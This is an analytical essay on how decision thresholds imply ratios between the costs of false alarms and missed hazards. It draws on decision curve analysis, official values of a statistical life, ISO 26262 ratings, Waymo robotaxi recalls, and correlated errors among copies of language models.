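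## Who decides what an error costs, and on what evidence?

Anthropic chose how readily its filters would block a request, and Uber chose how its test cars would respond to a possible hazard. Such a threshold implies how bad one error is relative to the other, even if nobody has written the ratio down. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy when the probability of high-grade prostate cancer is above 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

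### Working back from a threshold

If correct choices cost nothing, a threshold of $p^*$ implies that

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*}$$

Acting whenever the probability reaches 1% implies that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless action. People who judge a classifier by its accuracy treat the two errors as equally bad. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three research conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on two-way classifiers reported accuracy. They point out that in criminal sentencing, accuracy equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release.

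The ratio compares the results of two decisions, but it is easily mistaken for a comparison of two misfortunes. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke, that is as harmful as a heart attack. Among 1,000 people who would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents 100 attacks and causes 10 side effects, a net gain of 90. Among 1,000 people who would not, it causes 10 side effects with no benefit. The ratio is 90 to 10, or 9, and the threshold is 10%, even though the two harms are equally bad. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

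The calculation also fails if the designers doubted the probabilities. Suppose engineers know that a hazard is present in only 2% of the cases their software scores at 10%. If they set the threshold at 10%, they are accepting a ratio of 49, while an outsider would calculate 9. Uber's action suppression could therefore reflect either a high cost for needless braking or distrust of the software's alarms. Uber gave the second reason.

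A shortage of staff or equipment can set the threshold too. A hospital with 20 intensive-care beds may admit the 20 patients at highest risk, and the risk of the twentieth then depends more on the number of beds than on the harm of turning someone away. Before inferring a ratio from a threshold, an investigator should ask the designers whether they would keep that threshold if the probabilities were exact and there were enough staff.

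### Accident records and the value of a life

Accident records are the most direct evidence of what an error costs. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the US regulator of lorry and bus safety, adds an amount for lost quality of life to medical expenses, lost productivity and legal costs. That amount is a fraction of the value the government uses for a death. On a six-level scale of injury, the fraction is 0.105 at level 3, 0.266 at level 4 and 0.593 at level 5.

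Such records cover missed hazards better than false alarms, because few people file a claim after waiting five minutes behind a car that stopped unnecessarily. They also include few of the kinds of accidents that only automated cars have.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This "value of a statistical life" reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure does not account for whether people chose the risk or benefit from the activity that creates it.

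The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tried to make the value depend on age. In 2024 it issued guidance that, for some analyses, valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission said that the evidence came from only four stated-preference surveys, with participants such as parents in Milan and Orlando. It also objected that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday, and that the guidance conflicted with other agencies' practice and with the president's authority over regulators. The evidence for doubling was thin, but that doesn't show that people value risks to children and adults equally, so using a single value is also partly a policy choice.

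Official values can produce much larger cost ratios than intuition does. Suppose a car blocking a lane delays 100 people by two minutes each, and their time is worth $20 an hour. The delay costs about $67. If dragging a pedestrian causes a level 4 injury, the lost quality of life alone costs about $3.8 million, or 57,000 times as much. The invented cost matrix for the same choice used a ratio of 200.

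Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that traffic hits the stationary car and causes a level 3 injury, valued at about $1.5 million. The expected cost of blocking the lane rises to about $1,560, and the ratio falls to about 2,400. Both calculations use the same official value of a life. The difference comes from how often traffic hits a stopped car, which an engineer could investigate.

### Expert judgement

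When records are missing, a team can ask experts. In structured methods, the experts give their estimates and ranges separately so that a confident speaker doesn't sway the others. The organisers may first ask questions with known answers, then give more weight to the experts whose ranges were narrow and usually contained the truth. This can improve an estimate of how often traffic hits a stopped car, but it can't establish how many delays are as bad as one injury, because traffic experts have no special authority on that question.

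Without such structure, experts' assessments vary widely. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, cite a review that found significant differences between risk analyses by different teams. They add that the same expert may rate a hazard differently on another day. Having two teams work independently would help, but Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for carmakers with tight budgets and deadlines.

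### The ISO 26262 ratings

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, asks experts for ratings instead of costs:

| Rating | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, S0 to S3 | How badly a hazard could injure people in or near the vehicle | Delay, and the difference between one death and several |
| Exposure, E0 to E4 | How often a driver is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous | The size of the fleet |
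| Controllability, up to C3 | How likely the driver or other people at risk are to avoid the harm | The cost of avoiding it |

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. In the standard's table, when all three ratings are at least 1, a sum of 10 corresponds to D, 9 to C, 8 to B and 7 to A.

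A life-threatening hazard that nobody can control therefore gets level D if the situation arises on almost every drive, but only level A if it arises less than once a year for most drivers. If each car in a fleet of 4,000 meets such a situation once in ten years, the exposure rating is the second lowest of the five, but the fleet meets the situation more than once a day.

The letter ratings in ISO 26262 don't specify how many times worse one error is than the other. Engineers can rate "fails to brake" and "brakes needlessly" as separate hazards, but they can't derive from those two ratings the probability at which a car should brake. The standard also deals with malfunctions, and the investigators of the San Francisco dragging reported none. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that do harm while working as designed.

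Khastgir and colleagues note that higher ratings make development more expensive, which pushes the industry towards lower ones. They wrote explicit rules for rating severity and controllability and tried them in a workshop with safety experts. The rules reduced the variation between ratings, but experts could still interpret any gaps differently. Even when experts agree, a poor rule can lead them all to the same wrong rating.

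### Comparing classifiers before agreeing on a ratio

A team may not need an exact ratio to choose between two systems. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, compares systems over a range of thresholds. At a threshold of $p_t$, the net benefit of a classifier is

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives, and $n$ is the number of patients. The last factor is the number of true positives that one false positive cancels. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, so nine needless biopsies cancel the benefit of finding one cancer.

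The table compares two tests in a group of men, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. Test A, from Vickers and colleagues, detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Test B, invented for comparison, detects 70% and clears 80%. The last three columns give the net benefit per 1,000 men, which would be zero in every column if no one had a biopsy.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Test A | Test B | Biopsy everyone |
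|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 38 | 66 | 82 |
| 5% | 19 | 35 | 61 | 53 |
| 10% | 9 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 18 | 25 | −125 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1 | −7 | −286 |

Test B is better than test A at every risk threshold for biopsy below 25%. Vickers and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy, so doctors who disagree about the threshold can still agree on B. A biopsy for everyone would be better only for people with a threshold below 4%. Test A is more accurate, however, classifying 85% of men correctly against 79% for B.

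Net benefit also reflects calibration, which the usual measures of ranking ignore. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for the method, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One ranked patients better, with a score of 0.67 against 0.61, but gave somewhat miscalibrated probabilities. A doctor can't tell from these two facts which model to use, whereas net benefit combines ranking and calibration in a single figure.

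### A range that reversed a ranking

Flores and colleagues applied a related method to breast cancer prevention. Doctors may prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines have set the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. These thresholds imply that missing a woman who should have the drug is between 32 and 59 times as bad as treating one needlessly.

Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had tuned for a threshold of 2%. Over all possible thresholds, the tuned model was the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When they averaged the cost only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, with an average cost of 0.000545 against 0.000662. Moderate changes to the range didn't alter the ranking. The study used a single dataset, so it shows that the range can change which model is chosen, but not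 how often this happens.

Somebody must still choose the range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* (2026), a study of bleeding after tonsil surgery, used 5% to 20%, on the grounds that these thresholds were above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the point where not intervening would be unreasonable. The first reason is weak because the lowest sensible threshold depends on how burdensome the intervention is. For example, closer monitoring might be worthwhile at a risk of 2%.

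*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that the benefit and harm of a decision are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says that their ratio is usually subjective and differs between doctors and between patients. Showing results at several thresholds reasonably answers both criticisms, as long as one system performs best at all of them. If the curves cross within the plausible range, the team has to narrow that range.

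Flores and colleagues object that the method gives a detected case the same net value for every patient, although patients differ in how much they mind a treatment's side effects. An average of net benefit over many thresholds therefore has no clear meaning, and they propose averaging the costs of error instead. Both methods cover only two classes, so neither can directly compare agents with three or more scripts.

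Statisticians also disagree about whether to act on a difference that could be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone choosing between two buses should take the one with the shorter average journey, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is sensible when both options are ready to use. A company that would have to retrain its staff or replace its sensors has more reason to collect more data before switching.

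### Who bears each error

False alarms often burden the operator and its paying users, while missed hazards often endanger strangers. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Road workers were among the people in danger. California's regulator called the operations an imminent hazard to public safety and barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, a precaution that burdens the company and its passengers.

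An operator that counts only its own costs will tend to accept too many misses. If it bears the full cost of a needless stop but only a tenth of the cost of an injury, its ratio of injury cost to stop cost will be a tenth of the ratio for everyone affected. Liability and regulation can correct this difference. But caution can also harm strangers, as when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. A regulator that penalised only collisions could therefore make an operator too willing to stop in traffic.

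One answer is to minimise the total expected cost, counting everyone equally. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so a policy that lowers the total should lower most people's own risk over time. But the risks are uneven, since a road worker may spend every working day beside traffic and never ride in a robotaxi.

A limit on the risk to any one person would protect that worker, but it can also favour the deadlier of two policies. Suppose that no one may face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year from a fleet. One policy exposes 100 road workers to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 each, which amounts to 0.01 expected deaths. Another exposes a million pedestrians to a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million each, which amounts to 0.1. The limit forbids the first policy and allows the second, which causes ten times as many expected deaths.

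Consent would let people decide which risks to accept. Passengers can refuse a ride, but pedestrians can't refuse to share the street, and nobody could drive if every stranger had a veto. A regulator can decide for the public, although the people most at risk may have little influence over it. Appeals can correct some errors afterwards, such as ChatGPT's mistakes about a user's age, but they can't undo a serious injury.

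A sensible compromise is to limit each person's risk of serious injury, minimise total cost within that limit, and allow appeals against reversible errors. Total deaths also need a limit, because otherwise an operator could meet the individual limit by spreading the danger across more people.

### One fault in thousands of cars

A cost matrix usually treats each case separately, but copies of one program make the same mistakes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis whose software had trouble recognising construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the US road-safety regulator said every recalled vehicle had the fault.

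Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of stalling on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten cars stall, give or take a few. If all the cars share one fault, there may be a 1% chance that all 1,000 stall and a 99% chance that none do. The average is ten either way, so if harm is proportional to the number of stalled cars, the expected harm is also the same. But 1,000 stalled cars can close a city's roads, and ten can't. If harm grows with the square of the number, the expected harm is about 110 with independent failures and 10,000 with the shared fault.

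A request for help that does almost no harm on an ordinary day can do much more when many cars make it at once, as happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals in one day. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard if the company handles each car as an independent case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or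 fire.

Adding more copies of a model to check its decisions provides less protection than their number suggests. If the errors of $N$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model on forecasting questions, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten were worth about 2.2.

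Buying a second opinion from another company may help less than a customer expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models agreed with each other more than with the truth, especially if they were larger or came from the same company. Shared errors may also harm the same people repeatedly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the example of loan applicants, who gain much less from trying a second bank if it makes the same errors as the first.

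Variety also has drawbacks, however. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a single algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. It accepts that there are informational reasons to use several, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. A fleet operator usually has one version that performs best, so running others alongside it would mean accepting more ordinary errors to reduce the chance of a shared one. A shared program is also easier to correct. Waymo had finished updating its cars' response to police hand signals about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

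False alarms also do cumulative harm by causing alarm fatigue. A system that warned drivers of 80 in every 100 hazards would prevent 72 accidents if drivers acted on 90% of its warnings. A more sensitive version might catch 95 hazards, but if it raised so many false alarms that drivers acted on only 60% of its warnings, it would prevent 57. A team that counted each false alarm as only a moment's annoyance would choose the second version. The team should also count the later warnings that people will ignore because of false alarms.

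### Choosing with ranges

A team that can't agree on exact costs can start by listing every branch and every true state, including states that no label covers, and giving each cost a lower and an upper bound. It should then check which decisions stay the same across the whole range.

The earlier example of a fleet that expects 1,000 collisions shows how this works. By the estimates above, dragging a person costs $3.8 million and blocking a lane costs between $67 and $1,560:

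| Collisions | Probability of a person underneath | Expected cost of pulling over | Expected cost of staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | $189,000 | $63 to $1,480 |
| 90 | 0.3% | $11,300 | $66 to $1,550 |
| 900 | 0.01% | $378 | $67 to $1,560 |

In the first two groups, the car should stay put at both the lower and upper bounds for the cost of blocking a lane, even though the upper is 23 times the lower, so the team doesn't need to agree on a figure for those 100 collisions. In the third group, the best choice changes when a blocked lane costs about $378, which corresponds to a 1 in 4,800 chance that traffic hits the car and causes a level 3 injury. The team only needs to know whether that chance is above or below 1 in 4,800, and the answer may differ between a quiet street and a motorway.

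The team should vary the other figures in the same way. If dragging usually killed the victim, its cost would be $14.2 million and the switching point for the third group would move to about 1 in 1,100. If the true probability of a person underneath were 0.05% instead of 0.01%, pulling over would cost about $1,890, and the car should stay put in all 1,000 collisions. Checking the classifier's probabilities in this group may therefore be more useful than refining the estimated cost of a delay.

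If the evidence still doesn't settle the choice, the team can compare the most it could lose with each action. With the original figures, pulling over in the third group would cost at most $311 more than staying put and could save up to $1,180, so minimax regret would favour pulling over. But a camera that could see under the car might resolve most of these cases, and for 900 collisions it would be worth paying for.
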